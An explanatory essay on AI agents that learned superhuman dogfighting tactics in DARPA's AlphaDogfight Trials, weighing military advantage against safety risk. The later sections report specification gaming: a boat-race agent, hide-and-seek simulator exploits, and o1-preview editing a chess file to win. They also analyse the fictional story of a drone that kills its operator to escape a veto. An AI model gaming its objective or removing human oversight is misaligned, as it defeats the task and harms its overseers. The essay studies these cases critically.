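# Superhuman tactics learned in simulated combat: military advantage or safety concern?

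## The AlphaDogfight Trials and the question they raised

On 20 August 2020 a computer program flew a simulated F-16 fighter against an experienced US Air Force pilot and won all five of their dogfights. A dogfight is an air battle fought close enough for each pilot to see the other aircraft. The program, built by the small American defence contractor Heron Systems, had learned its tactics by trial and error in simulation. It won most of the dogfights with a head-on gun attack that the Air Force and the Navy forbid their pilots to practise.

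People have since cited the match to support two different views of military artificial intelligence. AI agents that learn to fight in simulation sometimes beat experts with tactics that people avoid, cannot perform or had not thought of. Some analysts see this as a source of military advantage, while others see it as a warning about weapons that are hard to predict, may escalate a crisis and leave people little time to intervene. The match had unusual rules, and published accounts disagree on the score.

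### Learning to fly by trial and error

The match was the last event of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2019 to 2020. The trials were preparation for a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, which aims to have software handle close manoeuvring while the pilot supervises several aircraft. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme, said in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) that the goal was to earn the respect of fighter pilots. DARPA began with the dogfight because it suits machine learning, with fixed rules, only two aircraft and a clear outcome.

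Eight teams took part: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and hosted the events, and its engineers later wrote the fullest account of them. Teams could choose their own methods, and some wrote rules by hand. Both finalists used reinforcement learning.

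Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In a simulated dogfight, the agent, the program at the controls, is told many times a second where the two aircraft are, how fast they are moving and which way they point. It responds by setting the throttle and control surfaces. A formula called the reward function scores the result, with high scores for damaging the opponent and low scores for, say, flying into the ground. The training software then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high total scores more likely. After enough repetitions, this produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Engineers choose the reward function and the opponents, but they do not write the manoeuvres. A way of fighting that emerges from this process is called a learned tactic.

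The method requires many fights, which the simulator could supply because it ran much faster than real time. It also requires opponents of the right strength. One solution is self-play, in which an agent trains against current and earlier copies of itself. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how APL trained its own practice agents this way. The newest version fought a stored pool of its predecessors, facing the stronger ones more often. Once it won often enough, a copy of it joined the pool and training moved on to the next version.

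Heron trained its agent, Falco, against a varied league of 102 agents, lead developer Benjamin Bell said in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. These agents had different reward functions, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Training took about five weeks in total and, by Heron's count, at least 4 billion examples.

The agents improved quickly. At the first trial, in November 2019, they struggled to keep the aircraft flying. By the second, in January 2020, Javorsek's pilots thought their flying looked a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard repertoire of close combat. In those two trials the teams fought only APL's agents. They fought one another in a practice event in May and again at the third trial in August, which became an online broadcast because of the pandemic.

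### The rules of the simulated fight

Every bout ran on JSBSim, an open-source flight physics model that engineers generally regard as accurate. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), the Lockheed Martin team's account of the contest, describes the other rules. Each bout matched two F-16s. An aircraft did damage for as long as its opponent was inside a narrow cone projecting from its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead, with more damage at shorter range. There were no missiles and, strictly speaking, no gun. A bout ended when one aircraft had no health left or dropped below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the bout was a draw.

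The cone was 2 degrees wide, or 1 degree on either side of the nose, which is probably why Aviation Week gives the figure as 1 degree. It was about 17 feet across at its near end and 105 feet at its far end. Hitting a manoeuvring fighter with it took very precise aim, but nobody had to pull a trigger or judge when to fire. Bell admitted that this spared Heron a problem, because training data on when to shoot are sparse.

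The simulator also gave the agents the opponent's exact position, velocity, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor noise. No real fighter has such perfect information, because radars and cameras make errors and lose their targets. DeMay and colleagues themselves list it among the "unrealistic characteristics" of the agents' success.

The pilot used the call sign "Banger". He belonged to the District of Columbia Air National Guard, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. APL had worked with current and former pilots on the display, which showed him the range to the other aircraft, the closing speed, the difference in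 altitude and an enlarged image of his opponent. The designers meant the display to give him the same information as the agent, but he had to read and interpret it on a screen, while the agent received exact numbers.

Some of the conditions favoured the human. A hard turn in a real F-16 presses the pilot down with up to nine times the force of gravity (9 g), and Banger felt none of it. Heron's agent, Falco, stayed within the F-16's g limits, so it did not win with turns that the real airframe could not survive. Banger could also change his tactics between bouts, but the rules barred agents from learning during the event, so Falco flew all five bouts with the same policy.

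### The final and the match

On the last day, the four best teams met in a knockout. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2 over 20 engagements, and Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. DeMay and colleagues attribute this to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from ahead. According to Bell, the two agents often flew straight at each other, both doing damage, and the one that kept its nose steady won. Heron's agent issued commands about 10 times a second, while many rivals seemed to issue 50, and Bell thought this made its flying smoother. Whenever the Lockheed Martin agent's cone slipped off the target for a fraction of a second, Heron's agent gained.

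The match against Banger followed, with five engagements at different altitudes. Each began from a neutral start, with neither side in a better position. The agent won the first four quickly, at or soon after the merge, the moment when two approaching fighters meet and pass. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said between rounds, as Pressman (2020) reported in Fortune. The agent also had strengths beyond the head-on shot. When Banger tried to dodge the oncoming aircraft, it twisted round behind him more easily than a human pilot could have.

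For the fifth bout Banger changed his approach. He manoeuvred aggressively out of the plane in which the two aircraft were turning, survived the early passes and took the fight down to the hard deck. In earlier trials Heron's agents had flown into the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations, and Bell believed Banger was trying to exploit this. But Heron had spent the months before the final removing the fault. The two aircraft circled at low altitude at 9 g until the agent won again. Banger lasted longer than in the earlier bouts but did not hit his opponent all day.

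The whole match took about ten minutes. Five bouts against one pilot is a small sample, but Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up, also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course by five bouts to none. Two companies with different designs had therefore trained agents that could defeat an expert under these rules. Whether they could do so outside these rules is a separate question. Javorsek told Fortune (2020) that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. DARPA and the Air Force later tested AI agents in flight on an experimental aircraft, the X-62A, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

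The agent beat the pilot 5-0, according to both DARPA and the organisers. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, is one of the best-known discussions of the match, but it wrongly gives the score as 15-0. That number probably comes from Commander Colin Price, who led a Navy fighter squadron and analysed the match in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*. Price counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent across the five bouts and none by the pilot. A single bout could include several because the simulated gun wore an aircraft down gradually.

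### A shot that pilots do not practise

The forward-quarter gunshot, in which one aircraft fires its gun from ahead at another that is approaching it, decided most of the bouts. Pilots have long known about this attack but seldom use it, and Price gives two reasons.

The first is difficulty. To hit a target with a gun, a pilot has to line up with its plane of motion, judge the range and aim the right amount ahead of it, all at once and continuously. This is hard even from behind, where the two aircraft are moving in roughly the same direction. Price estimates that a pilot attacking head-on has about three seconds to fire, and the pilot must also avoid a collision in that time. He calls it a low-probability shot even for someone willing to try.

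The other reason is the training rules. The US Air Force's rulebook for practice combat at the time, *AFI11-214* (2020), required attackers to break off any gun attack above 135 degrees of aspect once they were within 9,000 feet. Aspect is the attacker's position as an angle from the target's tail, so 0 degrees is directly behind and 180 degrees is directly in front. Within that range, the rule barred gun attacks from less than 45 degrees to either side of the target's nose. Fighters also had to stay at least 500 feet apart, and in unrestricted manoeuvring they could not go below 5,000 feet. The U.S. Navy's training manual, *Air Combat Maneuvering*, states that "head-on guns are prohibited." The Air Force kept its limit on gun attacks unchanged in *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), two years after the trials.

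The rules are strict because jets flying head-on close so quickly. Two jets approaching each other at 400 knots apiece close at about 1,350 feet per second, so they cover 9,000 feet in less than seven seconds and the last 500 feet in under four tenths of a second. If both pilots keep their jets pointed at each other to aim, they are on a collision course, and neither has much time to notice that the other has not turned away. The rule also removes the head-on shot from training altogether, at least at the ranges used in the trials, because the simulated gun reached 3,000 feet and a pilot who obeys the rule stops attacking at 9,000 feet.

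None of these limits applied in the simulator, and Javorsek said that both the pilot's aircraft and the agent's "routinely" broke the 500-foot and 135-degree limits. The limits exist to keep pilots alive in training and do not apply in real combat either, but pilots who train under them form habits. Banger told Aviation Week that he might not be comfortable steering into a position where he could hit something, or taking a shot from that angle, and that the agent would exploit this. The agent had no such habits, and a collision in the simulator could not kill anyone.

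The agent used a manoeuvre that pilots know but avoid, and used it with an accuracy that they cannot match. The event's commentators spoke of "superhuman aiming ability". Here, a superhuman tactic means one that beats expert humans under the rules of a given test, whether because the agent executes it better, chooses it better or both. At AlphaDogfight it was apparently both. All five bouts ran without the training limits, so the score does not show how much of the margin came from steadier aim and how much from taking a shot that the pilot had avoided throughout his career.

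### Two readings of the result

Much of the argument over what the match means concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Scharre gave a related example in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 talk that followed a visit to Ukraine. He had watched a drone pilot lock on to a target and take his hands off the controls while the software steered the drone into it. A person had still chosen that target, whereas an autonomous drone would find and attack targets by itself after launch.

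Heron's agent controlled every movement of the aircraft and aimed the gun, but it was not a weapon and never had to select a target. It had one opponent, which the rules defined as hostile, and it was given that opponent's exact position. An aircraft that carried such a policy and had the authority to pick its own targets and open fire would be an autonomous weapon system.

On one reading, the match was an early look at a military advantage. Scharre argues that the ability of AI systems to fight differently from people, and not just better, could be a major advantage in war. Banger said that in combat against a single adversary, he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the high-aspect shot for him. For this reading to hold, the tactic has to work when the agent tracks its opponent with imperfect sensors and when damage comes from real bullets rather than a cone. It also has to keep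 working after an enemy has seen it and begun to train against it. Commanders need a fair idea of where the agent will fail, or they will either leave it on the ground or trust it in the wrong fight. Finally, close combat, or whatever else the agent has mastered, has to matter enough to the outcome of a war to justify the effort.

On the other reading, it is worrying that the agent fought in a way its makers had not specified. Scharre is a source for this view too. In WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023), he discusses a program that was supposed to win a simulated boat race but instead piled up points by repeatedly circling through the same gate. He calls such "clever hacks" common in AI research and fears that countries may end up deploying quite dangerous AI weapons. In *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book, he considers whole wars, in which accidents or unexpected AI decisions could cause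 widespread devastation before anyone could step in, though he thinks this unlikely in the near or medium term. *AI Versus Ace*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, responded to the match by endorsing a global ban on autonomous weapons. An unfamiliar way of turning an aircraft is not enough to support this reading. The surprises must extend to things that matter outside the cockpit, such as whom the machine attacks, when it opens fire, or how an adversary in a crisis interprets its behaviour. They must also get past the tests engineers run before deployment and any limits they build in, and unfold too fast, or too far from any supervisor, for a person to stop them.

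## Why trained agents fight differently from people

An agent trained in simulation may fight differently from people for four reasons. It may carry out a manoeuvre more precisely than a person can, or it may have better information about the fight. Its reward function may leave out things that matter to a person, such as staying alive. Or its behaviour may be a simulator artefact, which works only because the simulation differs from the real world. All four can look like the same clever move on a screen, but they differ in their risks and in their value to an air force. Better aim, unlike an artefact, can carry over to a real aircraft.

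### Execution and information

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's runner-up agent, which sent new commands to the simulated F-16 50 times a second. It could therefore correct its aim 150 times during a three-second head-on pass. Scharre notes that OpenAI built a 200-millisecond delay into one of its game-playing agents to match human reaction time. A pilot reacting at that speed could respond to about 15 separate surprises in the same three seconds. Pilots also anticipate and steer continuously, so the agent's advantage is real but smaller than ten to one.

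A high command rate is only part of the explanation. Heron's agent won the final with a fifth as many commands, or about 30 in a three-second pass. Bell explained in Aviation Today (2020) that a slower controller has to commit to a flight path. When Heron's agent lined up a shot, it needed a path that would keep the opponent inside the cone for the next three seconds. Its precision came as much from choosing a smooth path as from correcting quickly.

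Agents also execute manoeuvres without physical strain. This made no difference in the match, because Banger felt no g-forces in his chair. In a real dogfight it would favour the machine, because a minute of hard turning would not worsen its aim.

Of the four reasons, better execution gives the strongest grounds for expecting a military advantage. It could also help crewed aircraft. Fortune mentions the idea of an app that reacts to an enemy's move faster than the pilot can. Scharre expects armed forces to trust this kind of advantage more readily than a plan they cannot understand, because everyone understands quick reflexes. The safety problem is mostly the lack of time to intervene. An agent that aims better than a pilot is still doing what the pilot would have wanted, but if it completes an attack in two seconds, a supervisor has to set its limits beforehand.

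Better information is a weaker basis for an advantage, because how much of that advantage survives outside the simulation depends on the aircraft's sensors. Lockheed Martin's agent received its opponent's altitude, attitude, velocity, rates of rotation and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). For some of these, it also received the change over the last fifth of a second. When an opponent began to roll into a turn, the roll appeared in the agent's data at once, while a pilot would have had to see the wings move. A radar measures distance and closing speed well but reveals much less about which way the other aircraft is banking.

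Training a policy only on exact numbers also creates a safety problem. The policy has had no practice with wrong ones, so good results in the simulator are weak evidence of how it will behave when a target's reported position jumps or disappears. Pope and colleagues listed imperfect and partial information among the first things they planned to add to their simulation. More recently, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DRG-MAPPO*, trained teams of simulated combat drones whose policies act only on each aircraft's own observations, although part of the training software receives data on the whole battle.

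### What the contest's score rewarded

Neither aim nor information explains why an agent should want to attack from ahead in the first place. For that, one has to look at the scoring. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside the opponent's cone. At a distance of d feet, between 500 and 3,000, the loss was

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The damage rate rose evenly from zero at 3,000 feet to 1.0 per second at 500 feet. Both aircraft started with a health of 1.0, so one second of perfect aim at 500 feet was enough to kill. At 1,500 feet, where the rate was 0.6, it took about 1.7 seconds.

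The damage formula includes distance but not the direction of attack, so at the same distance, a second of good aim did as much damage from ahead as from behind. An attacker behind the target can stay in position for a long time, but first has to win that position. From ahead, the attacker gets only one short pass, but can make it almost as soon as the fight begins.

One pass could be enough for a kill, which requires total damage of 1.0. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of v feet per second and the attacker aims perfectly throughout. They take 2500/v seconds to close from 3,000 feet to 500. The damage rate averages 0.5 over that stretch, so the total damage is 1250/v. At a combined speed of about 833 feet per second, the pass lasts three seconds and does 1.5 damage. At 1,250 feet per second, or about 370 knots for each aircraft, it lasts two seconds and does exactly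 1.0. At 400 knots each, the damage is 0.93 and the target just survives.

The two finalists fought differently between 800 feet and 500, a stretch that is 12 percent of the distance but yields 23 percent of the damage. Inside 800 feet, Lockheed Martin's agent tended to stop attacking and manoeuvre for a better position in the next exchange, while Heron's kept attacking. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, report that it scored 7 percent more shots than Heron's, but from farther away and so with less effect. It was usually shot down in the first nose-to-nose exchange, leaving Heron's agent with very little health. When it survived that exchange, it generally gained a commanding position.

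In a real aircraft, the attacker also runs out of room to turn away in those last few hundred feet. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, 500 feet leave 0.4 seconds before impact. Even if an aircraft could start a 9 g turn instantly, it would move only about 23 feet sideways in that time, less than the wingspan of an F-16. Turning away at 800 feet would give it 0.64 seconds and about 59 feet. Lockheed Martin's agent gave up chances to do damage in order to keep a margin that would have been valuable in real flight but didn't help it in the contest, because the rules as Pope and colleagues set them out contain no penalty for a collision.

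The simulator's scoring also favoured quick kills, and the quickest kill from a neutral start is head-on. The score was the opponent's accumulated damage averaged over the full 300 seconds of a bout, or zero if the agent itself had been destroyed. If damage continues to count until the time is up, a kill after 5 seconds scores about 0.98 and a kill after 150 seconds scores 0.5.

### How Lockheed Martin's agent learned to attack head-on

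Teams could train on rewards other than the simulator's own score, and Lockheed Martin wrote several reward functions because damage is rare early in training. An agent that can barely fly almost never gets its opponent into a 2-degree cone, so it gets no feedback on how to improve. Reward shaping deals with this by adding smaller rewards for steps engineers expect to lead to a win, such as pointing the nose towards the opponent.

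Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, had two layers. The lower layer consisted of three policies, each able to fly a whole fight alone:

- The control zone policy tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. Retired fighter pilots helped to design its reward function, which favoured being behind the other aircraft with the nose on it and penalised the reverse. It also included a penalty for coming too close, meant to stop the agent from overshooting an opponent it was chasing.
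- The aggressive shooter earned more for hits at short range, as in the contest. It often took the shot that would do the most damage, even if this left it open to a counterattack.
- The conservative shooter earned the same for near and distant hits. It learned to hold a scoring position even when each second did little damage.

Ten times a second, a fourth policy, the selector, chose which of the three lower policies should fly. Its reward function resembled the contest's damage formula but also rewarded pointing at the opponent. The engineers froze the lower policies before training the selector so that it did not have to learn to choose among policies that were still changing.

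The two shooters' reward functions explain the head-on attacks. They replaced the term for being behind the opponent with a penalty for any angle between the agent's nose and the other aircraft, wherever the two were. The direction the opponent faced mattered only because a separate penalty applied when the agent was in its line of fire. A shooter was therefore rewarded as much for a hit from ahead as for one from behind, provided it could avoid being hit in return. The shooters also had no penalty for coming too close.

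Every training bout also started with one aircraft already inside the other's engagement zone, and the agent was the attacker half of the time. This setup was deliberate, and Pope and colleagues write that it encouraged the aggressive shooter to take shots "from the side and head on".

Scharre writes that Heron's agent "learned this tactic all on its own". That would be only half true of Lockheed Martin's agent. Nobody programmed the manoeuvre, and the agent had to discover how to fly it, but its engineers chose a reward function under which frontal attacks scored well and started its training in positions from which it could easily make them. Heron may have built its winning agent differently. Bell said in a live question-and-answer session, reported by Aviation Today, that Heron used only reinforcement learning. That would rule out hand-written manoeuvres, but it doesn't show what Heron's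 reward functions favoured. Even training on the contest's score alone would have encouraged head-on attacks.

The organisers' own practice agent comes closer to learning unaided. APL trained it by self-play with a curriculum, a series of easier tasks that gradually approach the real one. DeMay and colleagues explain that a good curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary. They warn that shaping often encourages unintended behaviour and can keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the developer has already prescribed part of the answer. Developers also choose the curriculum, but it gives the agent less direction on how to win.

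The word "emergent" needs the same care in newer work. Liu and colleagues write that focus-fire, in which several aircraft concentrate on one enemy, emerged in their system without an explicit reward, but they also gave the agents an extra training task designed to foster it. Their reward function also has a familiar gap. One term is highest when an aircraft flies straight at a nearby enemy, whether that enemy is approaching or flying away. Other terms penalise losses and incoming missiles, so this does not make the drones reckless, but it still encourages a frontal approach.

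Training choices can also change a tactic by accident. Lockheed Martin had trained its agent with ten times the normal health, so a perfect pass at 1,250 feet per second removed only a tenth of the opponent's health, and a good position for the next pass mattered more than a little extra damage in this one. In the contest, a single pass could decide the bout. Pope and colleagues suspect that this difference made their agent break off too early. They also gave it no information about the opponent's remaining health, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent go. A different mistake could as easily make an agent too aggressive instead of too cautious, and describing the agent as "trained to win dogfights" would not reveal either mistake.

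The selector provides some evidence of how much reward shaping matters. In one late version, the engineers rewarded it only for hitting the opponent and avoiding being hit, and it had 91 more wins than losses against three test opponents. When they restored the reward terms for pointing at the opponent and staying above the minimum altitude, the margin rose to 119 after three days of training and 126 after four. The starting positions also changed slightly, so the improvement may not be due to the restored terms alone.

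A trained agent's different objective is a military advantage only if it reflects what the armed forces actually want. It is a safety concern because training gives no weight to anything the reward function omits. A pilot will avoid hitting an airliner even without having heard a rule against it, but a policy has no basis for doing so if its training included neither airliners nor a penalty for hitting them.

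### When a head-on shot stops paying

The missing collision penalty is easy to add on paper. Let C be the value of one's own aircraft, including any crew, measured in enemy aircraft. A head-on pass brings down the enemy with probability k, costs one's own aircraft with probability s, and ends in a collision that destroys both with probability c. If breaking off gains and loses nothing, the expected value of the pass is

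k − sC + c(1 − C)

This is positive when C is less than (k + c)/(s + c), the ratio of enemy to friendly aircraft lost.

The table gives the highest value of C at which the shot still breaks even against two opponents. One never scores a hit, like Banger against Heron's agent. The other wins a fifth of the exchanges, roughly like Lockheed Martin's agent, which lost the final 16 to 4. The collision probabilities are hypothetical, and the table assumes that every pass ends with at least one aircraft destroyed.

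| Chance of collision | Opponent never hits | Opponent wins one exchange in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 4.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 20 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.1 |

Suppose an air force values a fighter and its pilot at 20 enemy aircraft. Against the harmless opponent, the shot is no longer worth taking once the chance of a collision exceeds 5 percent. Against the better one, it is never worth taking, even with no risk of collision, because the air force would lose one aircraft for every four kills. The shot becomes somewhat more attractive if breaking off would expose the aircraft to attack, but a pilot may still be right to avoid it.

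For an expendable drone valued at a fifth of an enemy fighter, however, the shot is worth taking in every row of the table. Even a collision is a good result, since the drone's side loses 0.2 and the enemy loses 1. An agent trained with these values would have reason to ram an opponent it could not shoot down. A commander might welcome that over an empty sea, but the same policy would be dangerous in a training exercise or near friendly crewed aircraft.

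So part of the apparent superiority of Heron's agent may come from a difference in what counts as a loss. That part is a real advantage for cheap, uncrewed aircraft but mostly disappears for crewed ones. Somebody also has to choose C. If the engineers leave it out, as the contest's rules did for collisions, they in effect set it to zero.

### Exploiting a simulator or a score

Javorsek suggested a less flattering explanation the day after the match, saying the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact that we weren't thinking about", according to The Next Web. He mentioned "some peculiar behaviors" in the fights and said that modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed". A simulator contains only what its builders put in, and an agent that practises in it for billions of steps will come across their mistakes.

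*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), a well-known paper from OpenAI, describes two teams of agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Later the seekers began to "surf" by climbing onto a box, taking hold of it and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were not standing on the floor. In some runs, hiders forced the ramps out of the playing area by exploiting a flaw in how the simulator handled contact between objects.

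The same training process produced the shelters and the surfing, and both earned the agents a higher score. A person can see at once that the shelters would work with real boxes and the surfing would not, but the score does not reflect that difference.

A simulator artefact exploits an error in the simulated world. In specification gaming, the world may be accurate but the task is flawed, so the agent meets the literal terms of its score in a way its designers did not want. For example, the boat-race program went round in circles collecting points instead of trying to win. More capable systems do this too. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, asked language models to win at chess against a strong engine. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the position to put the engine hopelessly behind, and the engine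 resigned. These models had not trained in simulated combat, but the problem is the same, because altering the file met the literal instruction to win.

Neither kind of behaviour offers a military advantage. A tactic that exploits a flaw in the simulator fails in the real world, and one that exploits a flaw in the scoring earns points without achieving the objective. Both are a safety concern because they look like success during testing. The better an agent exploits either flaw, the higher it scores and the more likely its developers are to select it.

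### The drone that did not kill its operator

In 2023 the most widely shared military example of specification gaming turned out to be fictional. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone trained in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission, "but it got its points by killing that threat", as Verdict quoted him. In his account, the drone therefore killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, Hamilton said, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used, according to PolitiFact.

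No such simulation had taken place. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the service had not conducted any, according to Al Arabiya's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator* (2023). On 2 June the society added a correction to its website, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He called the story a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military and said the Air Force had never run that experiment.

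The story is therefore not evidence of what trained agents have done, but it has some merit as a thought experiment because it describes a real flaw in a reward function. If an agent earns points for destroying missile sites and an operator's refusals prevent it from doing so, it can raise its score by killing the operator. Penalizing that would still let the agent raise its score by destroying the communications tower that transmits the refusals.

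But a trained agent would reach this result only under particular conditions. The simulation would have to let the drone attack the operator and the tower, and the drone would have to do so often enough in training to learn that these attacks increased its reward. Most importantly, the drone would have to be allowed to fire unless someone told it to stop. In Hamilton's account, the operator "would say yes" before a strike. If the drone needs that approval, killing the operator gains it no reward, because a dead operator cannot approve a strike. Engineers can check whether the drone is allowed to fire by default before training begins.

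### Telling a discovery from an artefact

To find out which of the four reasons explain a learned tactic, engineers can change the conditions and see whether it still works. They can delay the agent's commands to test how much the tactic depends on execution, add errors to the agent's data to test how much it depends on information, or penalise collisions to test the role of the objective. To look for an artefact, they can move the agent to a second simulator with independently written physics, or randomly vary the aircraft's weight, drag and control delays. Pope and colleagues planned to use this last technique, called domain randomisation.

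Engineers can test whether a tactic depends on the simulator's conditions in two ways. The first is to change those conditions and run the existing policy. If it fails, the policy is fragile, but the tactic may still be sound, since an agent that has never trained with a noisy radar could fail for lack of practice. The second is to train a new agent under the changed conditions. If the new agent does not use the tactic, that is much better evidence that the tactic depended on the old conditions, though engineers would want several training runs because a single run may have missed it.

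It also helps to ask an expert to explain the move without referring to the simulator. A pilot can explain that a head-on shot would work because the target flies into the line of fire and the attacker does not have to get behind it first. Nobody can explain surfing on a box in this way.

By that standard the forward-quarter gunshot is not an artefact. Pilots knew about it long before the trials, and Heron's agent flew it within the F-16's g limits. But the simulation may have exaggerated how well it worked. The simulated cone did its damage instantly, whereas a real shell needs more than half a second to cover 3,000 feet. An F-16 carries enough ammunition for about five seconds of firing, but the simulated gun never ran out. The agent also had exact data and nothing to lose from a collision. DeMay and colleagues report no tests of Heron's agent without these advantages. Its victories therefore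 show that a machine can fly the attack very precisely, but they are not a reliable guide to how often it would succeed with a real gun.

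## The argument for a military advantage

The best-known case for treating learned tactics as a military asset is the 2023 essay in which Scharre discussed the AlphaDogfight match. Scharre is a former Army Ranger who later worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon. Most of his evidence comes from games: Go, chess, poker and the computer strategy games StarCraft II and Dota 2. He does not lay out a formal argument, but a case for lasting military advantage built on his evidence needs five premises:

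1. AI agents beat experts partly by fighting differently, and not only by doing the same things better.
2. The qualities behind their victories, such as speed, precision, coordination and well-judged risk-taking, are valuable in war.
3. These qualities carry over from games and simulators to real combat.
4. Opponents cannot soon match or counter them.
5. Winning more fights adds up to winning campaigns and wars.

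If the first three are true, an air force would fight better with such agents. It would stay ahead of a rival, and win wars as a result, only if the last two are also true. Scharre argues mainly for the first two. He accepts that the algorithms and tactics of particular games would not transfer to combat. He claims only that the general qualities could be "extremely valuable" there, and flight trials are a better test of that claim than any game.

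### Unfamiliar moves in Go, chess and poker

The most famous example of a machine playing differently from humans dates from March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one) on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn from an early age to play this move only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo had been trained on 30 million moves by human experts, and it estimated the chance of a human choosing this one at 1 in 10,000. Lee left the room. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's David Silver recalls that some players thought AlphaGo's human operator had misplaced the stone. The move turned out to be brilliant, and AlphaGo won the game.

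AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned entirely by self-play over 40 days. According to Silver, it first rediscovered the standard corner sequences people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. This is stronger evidence than a single surprising move, because the program had found the human way of playing by itself before moving on to something that won more often. AlphaZero, which learned chess by the same method, also developed its own style. It gives up pieces early for an attack that comes much later, and it favours moves that keep its options open.

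In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, partly by using overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. According to Noam Brown, who led the project, a person might bet between $25 and $150 when the pot is $100, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Strong players knew about overbets but avoided them because they associated them with weak players, who made them at the wrong moments. Pilots had likewise known about the head-on gunshot for decades but had not used it much. In both cases the machine's play showed that a neglected option works when the player executes it well enough.

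An unfamiliar style can also come from a different attitude to risk. Diplodocus, an agent from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to one another. In one game as England, it abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units, and later fought its way back to a very strong position. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta, told Dharna and colleagues that experienced players could probably raise their average results by copying its all-or-nothing openings. He still doesn't play them in full because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

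Scharre lists calculated risk-taking among the qualities that would be valuable in combat, but its value depends on how many times the gamble is repeated. Suppose a cautious plan always earns half a point, while a bold one earns a full point 60 percent of the time and nothing otherwise. Over 100 games, the bold plan earns about 60 points and the cautious one 50, so an agent trained to maximise its average score will choose the bold plan every time. This suits a commander who sends out hundreds of cheap drones, since the losses average out. A government that stakes its whole fleet on one battle at the same odds has a 40 percent chance of losing everything, with no fleet left to try again.

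### Beating people with the same forces

Strategy games are closer to war than Go or poker, because players command many units at once and can't see everything the enemy is doing. Scharre argues that since both sides' units have the same speed and abilities, a machine that wins must be better at command and control, which means gathering information, deciding what forces should do and directing them. In his boldest conclusion, he suggests that armed forces with such algorithms could leave their competitors "demoralized and helpless".

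Reaction speed complicates this comparison. In StarCraft II, an agent with no speed limit can steer each unit separately out of the line of fire, which makes it nearly invincible in small skirmishes. DeepMind therefore limited the final version of its StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, to 22 actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar still reached the game's top league, though it kept some mechanical advantage because a program wastes no clicks. After playing AlphaStar, the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz said that much of his own game relied on forcing opponents into mistakes, and the agent made few of them.

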